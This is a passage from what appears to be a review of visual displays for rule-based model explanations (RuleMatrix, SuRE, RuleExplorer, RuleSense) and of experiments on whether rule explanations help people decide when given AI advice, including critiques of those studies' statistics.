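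A vertical band to the left of the matrix represents the cases that no rule has classified yet. It narrows at each rule as the matching cases branch off. This reminds readers that a rule applies only to the cases left over from earlier rules, which participants tended to forget when Lakkaraju and colleagues asked them to describe a rule list.

Ming and colleagues tested the tool on nine people aged 22 to 30, six of them graduate students in computer science. After a 15-minute tutorial and five minutes of practice, participants used it to inspect a neural network that predicts diabetes, through a surrogate of 20 rules, each with one to three predicates. They had to match rules to written descriptions, find the rule that applied to a given patient, and say where the network was most likely to be wrong. They answered 120 of 126 questions correctly (95%) and took just under 15 minutes on average.

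Two of the six mistakes came from misreading the written answer options, for example by confusing "29 < x" with "x < 29". Ming and colleagues took this as a sign that text shows ranges less intuitively than graphics. However, these participants had to translate a picture into text, and someone reading the rules as text would not. Another participant had trouble understanding that all the predicates in a row must hold, which a written "and" might have prevented.

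### Drawing shared conditions once

A flat table repeats a predicate in every rule that contains it. If ten rules require High Calcium, the Calcium column shows "High" ten times, and the reader has to work out that these rules belong together. An ordinary tree would show High Calcium once but spread the predicates on any other feature across its branches.

Andrienko and colleagues describe SuRE's feature-aligned tree as a display of rules in which each column stands for a feature and each row for a layer of the tree. The Hierarchical Surrogate Rules algorithm generates these rules in a hierarchy.

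The imaginary mineral model from earlier shows the principle. R1 and R4 both require High Calcium, while R5 and R6 both require Low Iron:

| Layer | Calcium | Iron | Magnesium | Zinc | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | | | | |
| 2 | | | | Low | High (R1) |
| 2 | | | High | | Low (R4) |
| 1 | | Low | | | |
| 2 | | | | Medium | Low (R5) |
| 2 | | | Medium | | Low (R6) |

A reader starts with a shared predicate in layer 1 and follows a branch down to the rule's other predicate, which has its own column in layer 2. For example, R1 combines High Calcium and Low Zinc. If Calcium is low, the reader can rule out R1 and R4 after one check. The reader can still compare the Zinc predicates by looking down one column.

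More generally, if *n* rules share *k* predicates, the number of times those predicates appear is

in a flat table: *n* × *k*

in the tree: *k*

Ten rules that share two predicates therefore need 2 entries for those predicates instead of 20. This only works when the predicates match exactly. R2 requires "Medium or High" Calcium, so it cannot go under "High" even though the two conditions overlap. The reader also has to combine entries from several rows to reconstruct one rule, which becomes harder as the tree gets deeper.

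Yuan and colleagues ran a usability study with 24 volunteers and observed seven domain experts using the system. They report that participants could use feature-aligned trees for non-trivial tasks with very high accuracy, which is good evidence that people can learn to read the display. But any difference in performance between an aligned tree and a text list could come from the columns, the hierarchy or both. The study did not compare a feature-aligned tree with a flat table of the same rules, which would be the most useful comparison because the 2021 experiment already supports columns.

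The usefulness of a readable display also depends on how well its rules match the model. Li, Yang and colleagues, who built a later tool, compared several methods of choosing 80 rules to represent a large model. The rules chosen by SuRE's algorithm agreed with the model on 57% to 93% of test cases, depending on the data and model. Those from RuleMatrix's algorithm agreed on 77% to 97% and did better in all 12 comparisons. Li, Yang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and SuRE has adjustable settings, so careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

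### Eighty rules at a time

That later tool, RuleExplorer (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), is designed for models that combine many decision trees. Li and colleagues presented it at IEEE VIS in November 2025. One of the models they inspected, which predicts share prices, contains 81,000 rules, so a person viewing 80 rules per screen would need more than 1,000 screens to see them all.

RuleExplorer keeps the matrix of rules and features. In each filled cell, a dark area marks the values that satisfy the predicate and a lighter area marks the rest, much like the strips in the 2021 experiment. The colour of the row shows the prediction. The first screen has up to 80 representative rules. Li and colleagues chose this limit to suit the screen and the experts who advised them.

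The program picks rules that together reproduce the model's predictions as closely as possible, but it also favours unusual ones. To find these, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts each rule's outcome from its conditions:

anomaly score = 1 − *p*

Here *p* is the probability the statistical model assigns to the rule's actual outcome. Suppose most rules about unemployed applicants with low incomes predict rejection, and the statistical model assigns approval a probability of 10%. A rule that approves such an applicant then has an anomaly score of 0.9.

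When a user selects some rules and zooms in, RuleExplorer chooses a new set of representatives from the hidden rules most similar to them. These new rules resemble the selected ones but may not share any of their exact conditions, unlike in SuRE's feature-aligned tree, where a predicate at the top belongs to every rule below it.

In one case study, a bank account manager and a data scientist inspected a model that approves credit card applications. Of the 20 rules with the highest anomaly scores, they traced two to wrongly labelled cases and 16 to misleading patterns in the data. One rule approved young, single, unemployed applicants with modest incomes. It covered only one case, an 18-year-old recorded as having ten years of work experience.

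After the two experts corrected labels and added data, the model's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 88.6%. That gain is hard to interpret because only about 170 of the 500 test cases came from the original data. The same two experts labelled the rest, which were synthetic, so the new model may have scored higher partly because it had learned their way of labelling. The experts did find real oddities in a model with 7,085 rules, but they might also have found them in a text list sorted by anomaly score.

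### Counting rules instead of drawing them

Andrienko and colleagues' tool, RuleSense, can show small groups of rules in a table, but its overview doesn't show individual rules at all. It divides each feature's range into intervals and counts how many rules for a given outcome include each interval. Darker cells stand for higher counts. For the three high-risk rules in the mineral model, the overview would contain these numbers:

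| Feature | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Iron | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Magnesium | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zinc | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The display stays the same size whether there are three rules or 10,000. A reader can answer a prediction characterization question almost immediately, since High Calcium has the highest count. But the display no longer shows which conditions occur together, so the reader cannot tell whether High Calcium occurs with Low Zinc or High Zinc.

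Filtering recovers some of this information. If the reader keeps only the rules that include High Calcium, the count for High Zinc drops to zero and the count for Low Zinc stays at one. But the reader has to think of the right filter, while a full table shows the combination from the start.

A count of rules can also mislead readers about importance, because a rule that applies to two cases adds as much to the count as one that applies to thousands. Andrienko and colleagues chose to count rules this way because they wanted RuleSense to work without data and to reveal implausible rules even if those rules rarely apply.

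*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026), a newer tool by some of the same researchers, addresses this problem by drawing the rule counts as squares on top of a heatmap of feature attributions. A large square on a pale background means that many rules use a range of values but the range has little effect on the prediction. In an evaluation with three specialists, participants found the tool useful for identifying influential features, but the one without a background in explainable AI found it harder to relate the rules to the attributions.

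### Searching for contradictions

Some problems are hard to see in any display, so RuleSense also searches for them automatically. It reports a contradiction when one rule is strictly more general than another but predicts something different:

```
If Calcium is High, then risk is High
If Calcium is High and Zinc is Low, then risk is Low
```

Everybody who satisfies the second rule also satisfies the first, so these people get two different predictions. If both rules predicted High, the second would be redundant, and RuleSense would report that too.

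This definition leaves out rules that only partly overlap. In the mineral model, a person with High Calcium, High Magnesium and Low Zinc satisfies both R1 and R4, and these rules predict opposite outcomes. The search would miss this conflict because neither rule is more general than the other.

Andrienko and colleagues tried the method on a model that recognises what fishing vessels are doing from their movements. The model combined 100 decision trees and had 9,939 different rules. The program found 113 contradictory rules and 311 redundant ones, and removing them left 9,515. The researchers then used filters to find rules that made no sense, such as 144 that concluded a vessel was entering or leaving a port without checking its distance from one. Removing these and other implausible rules left 8,903.

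Accuracy on 4,798 test cases was 99.33% both before and after the cleaning, so the removed rules were not necessary for this accuracy. This doesn't show that the remaining rules are sound, because so many rules contribute to each prediction that a few hundred can be wrong without affecting the result. The model is also still very large, with about 90% of its rules remaining.

Contradictions are also normal in this kind of model, where many trees vote on each prediction. Two of the experts who evaluated RuleSense pointed this out, and one warned that removing even redundant rules could upset the balance of votes. Andrienko and colleagues advise against removing rules without data to check the effect. The search is probably most useful for finding places where the model's logic is unstable and a person should look more closely.

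### What filtering and sorting add

In RuleExplorer, clicking on a feature groups the rules by their conditions on that feature. The program can also group rules by several features, starting with the first and then rearranging rules only within the resulting groups. Someone who cares most about income and someone who cares most about past defaults can therefore each order the same rules to suit their needs.

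Filtering saves even more reading. To see how far it could shrink the advantage of alignment, suppose a screen has 80 rules with five predicates each, over 14 features, and 20 of the rules mention income. By the counting method used earlier for text lists and tables, a reader with a question about income checks:

| | Text list | Aligned table | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a filter | 400 names | 94 headers and cells | 306 |
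| Only rules that mention income | 100 names | 34 headers and cells | 66 |

The table still requires less reading, but the filter removes more than three quarters of its advantage. Highlighting the word "income" in the text would reduce the difference further. Alignment would then help mainly with comparing values and finding combinations, so the large time savings reported in 2021 may not carry over to tools with good filters.

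Filters can also hide important rules. RuleMatrix lets users collapse rules that few cases support, and Ming and colleagues set the minimum at 2% of the data in their diabetes example. A similar filter on the credit-card model would have hidden the rule based on the 18-year-old, since it covered only one of about 500 training cases. People should filter out rare rules when they want to understand a model's usual behaviour, but start with them when looking for mistakes.

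Hiding a rule in a rule list creates another difficulty, because the rules below depend on it. RuleMatrix sensibly leaves a collapsed row in place of the hidden rules.

### Why empty cells limit the number of rules

RuleMatrix can draw more than 100 rules over more than 30 features, but Ming and colleagues consider it validated only for fewer than 60 rules and 20 features. Even this range goes beyond their test with participants, which used 20 rules and 8 features.

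Adding features is a particular problem because most cells in a large table are empty. The share-price model started with 140 features, and none of its trees had more than 14 tests on any path. A rule could therefore use at most 14 features, leaving at least 90% of its row empty. A screen of 80 such rules would need 11,200 cells, at least 10,080 of them empty.

RuleExplorer handles this by sorting the features by how often the rules use them and splitting them into pages. Users can pin a feature to the front page. This works well if the rules mostly use a few features, which Li and colleagues say is typical of models made of many trees. But a rule may have one predicate on the first page and two on the third, and a reader who saw only the first page would think the rule was much more general than it is. Showing at the end of each row how many of the rule's predicates are on other pages would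 reduce this risk.

The feature-aligned tree removes repeated entries instead of empty columns, so it helps most when many rules share conditions. The RuleSense overview has neither repeated entries nor empty columns because it does not show individual rules. None of these designs lets a person read hundreds of complete rules at once, and probably no design could.

### What the evaluations can show

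The evaluations differ a lot in what they asked people to do:

| Tool | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| RuleMatrix | 9 people, 6 of them graduate students in computer science | Answered test questions, 95% of them correctly |
| SuRE | 24 volunteers and 7 domain experts | Volunteers did reading tasks with very high accuracy, and experts used the system under observation |
| RuleExplorer | 6 experts | Used the tool and gave interviews, and 3 of them took part in case studies |
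| RuleSense | 4 machine-learning experts and 1 epidemiologist | Discussed or commented on slides about the method |

None of these studies had a comparison group that saw the same rules as a text list with the same filters and sorting, so good performance could have come from the alignment, the graphics, the filters, the tutorial or easy questions. In 2021, Yuan and colleagues knew of no controlled experiment on RuleMatrix or two similar designs, which was one reason they ran their own. Li and colleagues leave a comparison of RuleExplorer with other interactive tools to future work. The controlled evidence for alignment therefore still comes from a static display of 18 rules, and the tool studies show only that people can work with aligned displays in more realistic settings.

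Small groups can easily miss problems. If a fault in a display would confuse a share *q* of its users, the chance that none of *n* participants runs into it is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a fault affects one user in five, the chance that no participant encounters it is less than 1% with 24 participants, 21% with seven and 33% with five. SuRE's usability study was therefore much more likely to reveal common reading problems than the expert evaluations.

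The experts were not always independent either. All six people who evaluated RuleExplorer belonged to a group of eight that helped set its design goals. They liked that the matrix resembled an ordinary data table, but people tend to approve of tools designed around their own requests. Familiarity may still matter a good deal. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) tested a different display on two participants, and both found the ordinary decision-tree view easier to understand because they already knew it. The less experienced participant could not tell how well the selection on screen represented the whole model, a question that also arises with RuleExplorer's 80 rules.

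The RuleSense evaluation provides the least evidence about usability, because the experts worked from slides. One of the four machine-learning experts had a three-hour interview, and the other three gave written answers. The epidemiologist had a 90-minute online session about a model that predicts COVID-19 levels in Spanish provinces. The researchers had to help the epidemiologist interpret the displays, and they concluded that a specialist without a background in machine learning or visual analysis would probably struggle to use the tools alone.

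With that help, however, the epidemiologist noticed that the model treated each week's infection level separately and did not capture whether infections were rising or falling. The model also lacked data on travel between regions, which could explain why mobility seemed to matter so little. A score of 91% on test cases would not have revealed these problems. Expert sessions are a good way to find out what people might discover with a tool, but they cannot show which part of the display made the discovery possible.

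## Whether rule explanations improve decisions made with AI advice

The epidemiologist who evaluated RuleSense had 90 minutes to look for faults in one model, but a bank employee deciding whether to follow an AI's advice on a loan application may have only a few minutes. Several experiments have tested whether people make better decisions when AI advice comes with an explanation. In those that used if-then rules, people tended to like the rules, but their decisions did not clearly improve.

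### Why more agreement can mean worse decisions

In many of these experiments, people first decide on their own, then see the AI's advice and make a final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible outcomes when either the first decision or the advice is wrong, but not both:

| First decision | Advice | Person keeps the first decision | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
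| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the first row where the person keeps the right decision. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the second row where the person switches to the right advice. Ideally, both would be 100%. If the person's first decision matches the advice, the final decision doesn't show whether they relied on the AI.

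The quality of the final decisions depends on how much correct advice people follow and how much wrong advice they reject. For a yes-or-no decision,

accuracy = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

where *a* is the share of advice that is right, *c* is the share of right advice that people follow and *w* is the share of wrong advice that they follow. Suppose an AI is right about 70 of 100 loan applications, and an explanation makes its advice more convincing:

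| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 60 of 70 | 65 of 70 |
| Wrong advice followed | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Agreement with the AI | 70 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Right decisions | 60 + 20 = 80 | 65 + 10 = 75 |

Agreement rises by 15 points and accuracy falls by 5, because most of the additional advice that people follow is wrong.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the accuracy people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely from the accuracy they lose by failing to tell good advice from bad. The person in the middle column followed 70 of the 100 recommendations, chose them well, and was right 80% of the time. Someone who followed 70 at random would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

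Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that the central promise of keeping a human in the loop is that the human can complement the AI. In practice, they write, people often cannot judge whether a recommendation is correct, so they follow wrong advice and override right advice. A useful explanation would help people distinguish right advice from wrong.

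Measuring only final accuracy can miss a change in how people use advice. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people seemed to follow more of the wrong advice when the AI also displayed a predicted outcome. Accuracy was still about 66% in all three conditions, so they must have followed more of the right advice too.

### Loan decisions with three kinds of explanation

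Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, compared rules with two other kinds of explanation in predictive process monitoring, where a model uses records of an unfinished business process to predict how it will end. They trained a model made of many decision trees on loan applications to a Dutch financial institution, adding invented features such as income and credit score to the data. The model predicted the outcome correctly in 85% of cases.

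The researchers analysed answers from 179 people, including students, doctoral researchers and users of Prolific. Each person judged four applications. For each one, they saw the AI's prediction and a statement of its accuracy, made a decision, then saw an explanation and decided again. The explanation was a list of important features, a rule (an anchor) or a counterfactual.

About half the participants read that the AI was 96% accurate and the rest that it was 63% accurate, although the model was the same. This made six groups of about 30 people each. Two of the AI's four predictions were right, so a person who always followed it would make two correct decisions, the same as the average from flipping a coin.

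These are the averages before and after the explanation:

| Stated accuracy | Explanation | Correct decisions (of 4) | Agreement with the AI (of 4) | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Feature importance | 2.14 → 2.21 | 3.17 → 2.90 | 3.57 → 3.61 |
| 96% | Rule | 2.27 → 2.23 | 3.13 → 3.30 | 3.88 → 4.07 |
| 96% | Counterfactual | 1.70 → 1.85 | 3.59 → 3.41 | 4.02 → 3.97 |
| 63% | Feature importance | 2.13 → 2.45 | 3.42 → 3.16 | 3.78 → 3.87 |
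| 63% | Rule | 2.39 → 2.52 | 3.29 → 3.23 | 3.73 → 3.81 |
| 63% | Counterfactual | 2.39 → 2.84 | 3.16 → 3.48 | 3.78 → 3.66 |

Rules did not significantly change the number of correct decisions (p = 0.69), agreement (p = 0.72) or confidence (p = 0.14). Feature importance reduced agreement (p = 0.025), and counterfactuals increased the number of correct decisions by 0.31 on average (p = 0.002).

Chae and colleagues tested whether each kind of explanation changed people's decisions but did not compare the kinds with each other, so their results do not establish that counterfactuals are better than rules. From the published effect sizes, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of rules runs from about −0.2 to +0.3 correct decisions. The gain from counterfactuals was about 0.26 larger than the gain from rules, with a margin of error of roughly 0.31.

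The result for counterfactuals has a more serious problem. Because exactly two predictions were right, the averages for agreement and correct decisions determine how many right and wrong predictions people followed:

right predictions followed = (agreement + correct decisions − 2) / 2

wrong predictions followed = (agreement − correct decisions + 2) / 2

For the counterfactual group with the 63% label, the first formula gives an average of (3.48 + 2.84 − 2) / 2 = 2.16 correct predictions followed, but there were only two correct predictions to follow. Either one of the averages or the description of the four cases must be wrong. This group also improved the most, so the study's main positive finding is unreliable until someone explains the discrepancy.

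The figures for rules are at least possible. After seeing a rule, people with the 96% label followed 88% of the right predictions and 77% of the wrong ones. People with the 63% label followed 94% and 68%. If they behaved the same way with the model's usual mix of cases, 85% of them right, the second group would make the correct decision in

0.85 × 0.94 + 0.15 × 0.32 = 85% of cases

which is no better than always following the AI. The first group would do worse than that. These percentages also depend on the published averages, so an error in the scoring could affect them too.

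### A label of 96% and a preference for rules

Before seeing any explanation, people shown the 96% label made 0.26 fewer correct decisions than people shown the 63% label (p = 0.026). Chae and colleagues suggest that the high figure made people trust the AI too readily, but people agreed with the AI almost equally often under both labels.

Nearly all the difference comes from the people who were about to see counterfactuals. Among the others, the averages were about 2.21 with the 96% label and 2.26 with the 63% label. The people about to see counterfactuals had not yet seen anything different from the others, so chance is a likely explanation for much of the effect.

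Participants were most satisfied with rules and found them the easiest to understand. Rules received an average satisfaction score of 3.80 out of 5 with the 96% label and 3.61 with the 63% label, compared with 3.66 and 3.39 for feature importance and 3.41 and 3.19 for counterfactuals. Chae and colleagues conclude that rules balance satisfaction and simplicity but do not significantly improve decisions, which is a fair summary of their data.

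Rules may work better in other settings. Chae and colleagues describe a 2023 stock-trading study by Cau and colleagues in which both rules and feature importance improved decisions, but only when the AI's accuracy was high. In a follow-up with text and images, the effect of explanation style depended on the domain.

### Rules compared with advice alone

Everyone in the loan experiment eventually saw an explanation, so a second chance to think could have caused some of the changes. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) by giving some people the AI's prediction without an explanation.

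The study's 300 participants judged either whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or whether a person had a high income. In each task, 50 people worked without AI, 50 saw an AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an anchor rule. Everyone judged 50 test cases and learned the correct answer after each one. The AI was correct in about 69% of the reoffending cases and 84% of the income cases.

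On the income task, people who saw the AI's prediction were more accurate than people who didn't, but adding a rule made no significant further difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, the three groups did not differ significantly. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but there was no evidence that rules improved this ability.

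Only 14 of the 200 people with AI advice were more accurate than the AI, and 10 of those 14 had seen predictions without rules. Alufaisan and colleagues planned the experiment to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small benefit from showing the rules.

The researchers chose anchors partly because participants in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment had used them to predict a model's output precisely. Being able to predict the output is less useful when the AI's prediction is already on the screen. The person needs to know whether that prediction is right, and a rule can accurately describe the model's behavior even when the model is wrong.

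The comparison with advice alone matters for interpreting other studies. On the income task, people who saw both a prediction and a rule did significantly better than people with no AI. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the group that saw only predictions, it would have been reasonable but wrong to credit the explanations for the improvement.

### Insulin advice that was wrong a third of the time

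van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested explanations of advice about insulin doses. Their participants did not have diabetes and imagined being a patient who had to choose a higher or lower dose than usual. A rule-based explanation gave the conditions for the advice and for the alternative. An example-based explanation instead described two similar past situations, one in which the given advice had been correct and one in which the alternative had. The researchers wrote both kinds by hand.

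The first experiment, with 45 people, tested understanding. After 18 practice situations, participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it. People who had seen rules were significantly better at naming the factor, but not at predicting the advice. They also rated their own understanding higher than people without explanations did, but these ratings did not correlate with their scores on either task. Ratings and comprehension also did not match in Delaunay's experiment.

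People without explanations already named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The situations may have been too intuitive for explanations to help much. Several participants said they had trouble applying the explanations to new situations, and some wanted to know why a rule held.

A second experiment, with 45 new participants, measured decisions. This time the system used some incorrect thresholds. For example, the dose should have been higher above 26 °C, but the system raised it only above 31 °C, so its advice could be wrong at 29 °C. During practice, participants learned after each decision whether it had been correct, and 12 of the 18 pieces of advice were right. They then made 30 decisions with the advice and explanation in view.

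The number of correct decisions did not differ significantly between rules, examples and no explanation (p = 0.19). Rules could have helped here, because a person who saw the system's threshold and learned that its advice had been wrong at 29 °C could work out that the threshold was too high.

People given explanations followed the advice more often than people without them. The difference was clear for examples (p < 0.001) but marginal for rules (p = 0.049). van der Waa and colleagues report that the result for rules also depends on excluding one person who followed only a third of the advice, so the evidence that rules make advice more persuasive is weak.

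They conclude that people with explanations followed the advice more often "even when this advice was incorrect", but they reported only how often people followed advice overall, not how often they followed wrong advice. The claim still has some support, because the experiment detected no change in accuracy. Following an additional piece of advice adds a correct decision if the advice is right and removes one if it is wrong. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, half of the additional advice that people followed must therefore have been wrong. With only about 15 people per group, however, the experiment could have missed a change in accuracy.

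### From faster reading to better decisions

Aligned columns helped people answer questions about rules faster in 2021. For faster reading to improve decisions made with AI advice, several other things have to happen:

| Step | What the person has to do | Studies that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Read the explanation | Spillner and colleagues |
| Comprehension | Understand what it says | van der Waa and colleagues (first experiment), Xuan and colleagues |
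| Correct view of the model | Know what follows from it and what it leaves open | van der Waa and colleagues (first experiment), Xuan and colleagues |
| Calibrated reliance | Follow right advice and reject wrong advice | Chae, Alufaisan, van der Waa (second experiment) and Spillner, with their colleagues |

A person can fail at any step. Someone may read a rule quickly and correctly but have no way of knowing that its threshold is wrong. They may also use the time saved to finish sooner instead of thinking about the case. None of these studies tested the same people on all four steps, so they cannot show how much of a gain at one step carries over to the next. Van der Waa and colleagues measured understanding and decisions in different people, partly to prevent learning in one test from affecting the other.

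### How much attention people pay

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to test how the presentation of explanations affects trust, but found that many participants barely looked at the explanations. The 283 people in their analysis predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the students.

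In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction telling people to choose the wrong answer. Of those who saw it, 87% did not follow it. People spent less than five seconds on their final choice in 45% of all cases.

The hidden instruction exaggerates the problem, though, because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everybody's first choice and people had little reason to read further. People generally spent about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them. Their accuracy also improved with the AI's help, from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one, close to the AI's own 73%. Quick final choices were no less accurate than slow ones, perhaps because people spent longer on harder cases.

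In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, people with an aligned table needed up to 30 seconds to answer one question about 18 rules. Someone who spends only five seconds on an explanation will understand little of such a table, however good its layout. They are more likely to read a single short rule, but they may skip even that. In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, adding a rule did not meaningfully increase the time people took.

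*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier research that attributes over-reliance on AI to superficial engagement with its suggestions and explanations. One response is cognitive forcing, or designing the task so that people have to think, for instance by making them decide before they see the advice. A 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, reviewed by Spillner and colleagues, found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less.

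*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of methods for improving reliance, also reports positive effects from cognitive forcing and deliberation. Its overall findings are mixed, and several methods had a neutral or negative effect. Making people decide first may also have a drawback. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people who took longer over their first choice were less likely to change it, which is a problem when the AI is right.

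### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People who pay attention to an explanation may still draw conclusions it does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people and models that predict disease risk. Half the participants saw explanations of a decision tree, and the other half saw explanations of a logistic regression. Each person saw four kinds of explanation: a chart of feature importance, a map of how the prediction changes with two features, a counterfactual, and the model itself.

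For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to judge only one of them. For example, a chart may show that body mass index is important to a model without showing whether a higher value raises or lowers the predicted risk.

When the explanation contained the answer, people were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with feature importance, 53% with counterfactuals and 50% with the model itself. When it did not, the best result was 39%, with counterfactuals, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. The map and the feature-importance chart were easiest to understand, but people were also more likely to misinterpret what these left out.

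People chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times out of eight on average, although it was the correct answer four times. Some may have assumed that an explanation must contain the answer if a survey question asks about it. If so, people would make fewer of these errors in normal use.

When shown feature importance or the model itself, people who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were more confident than those who recognised that they could not. People were also worse at recognising missing information with the decision tree than with the logistic regression, even though they understood the stated information roughly equally well. Some assumed the feature at the top of the tree was the most important, which is not always true.

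Separate if-then rules, which the experiment did not include, leave similar gaps. A reader who sees the anchor that predicts a bad loan for credit scores of 649 or lower may wrongly conclude that the model approves everyone with a higher score. A bank employee who made that mistake might trust the AI's next recommendation for the wrong reason. Xuan and colleagues did not measure decisions, so it is unclear how often such misreadings change them.

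### Whether the display itself changes decisions

No known experiment varies the layout of rules and measures decisions made with AI advice. The closest evidence is from Spillner and colleagues, who presented feature importance as coloured highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as text. A fourth group saw only the AI's suggestion.

People took 1.9 times as long to make their final choice with highlights as without an explanation, 3.2 times as long with bar charts and 4.0 times as long with text. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, their odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with bar charts and 6.5 times as high with text as without an explanation. Spillner and colleagues describe these figures as how many times as likely people were to switch, but odds are not probabilities. If 36% of people would switch without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 6.5 would raise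 that to 79%, slightly more than twice as many.

The displays were tested under different conditions. The groups with highlights or no explanation took part in a first round, in which the researchers had decided the AI's suggestions in advance. The groups with bar charts or text took part in a second round, which used a real model and a different method of calculating feature importance. Of the three displays, only bar charts and text were tested under the same conditions, and their estimated effects on switching are too uncertain to tell apart.

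More switching did not always improve decisions. Across all displays, people switched to the AI's suggestion 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Among people with no previous AI experience, the rates with text were almost equal, at 77% and 73%. People with AI experience did better with text, at 51% and 37%, but with bar charts they switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59%) than when it was right (53%). These subgroup results are exploratory, but they are a good reason to test new rule layouts with both right and wrong advice.
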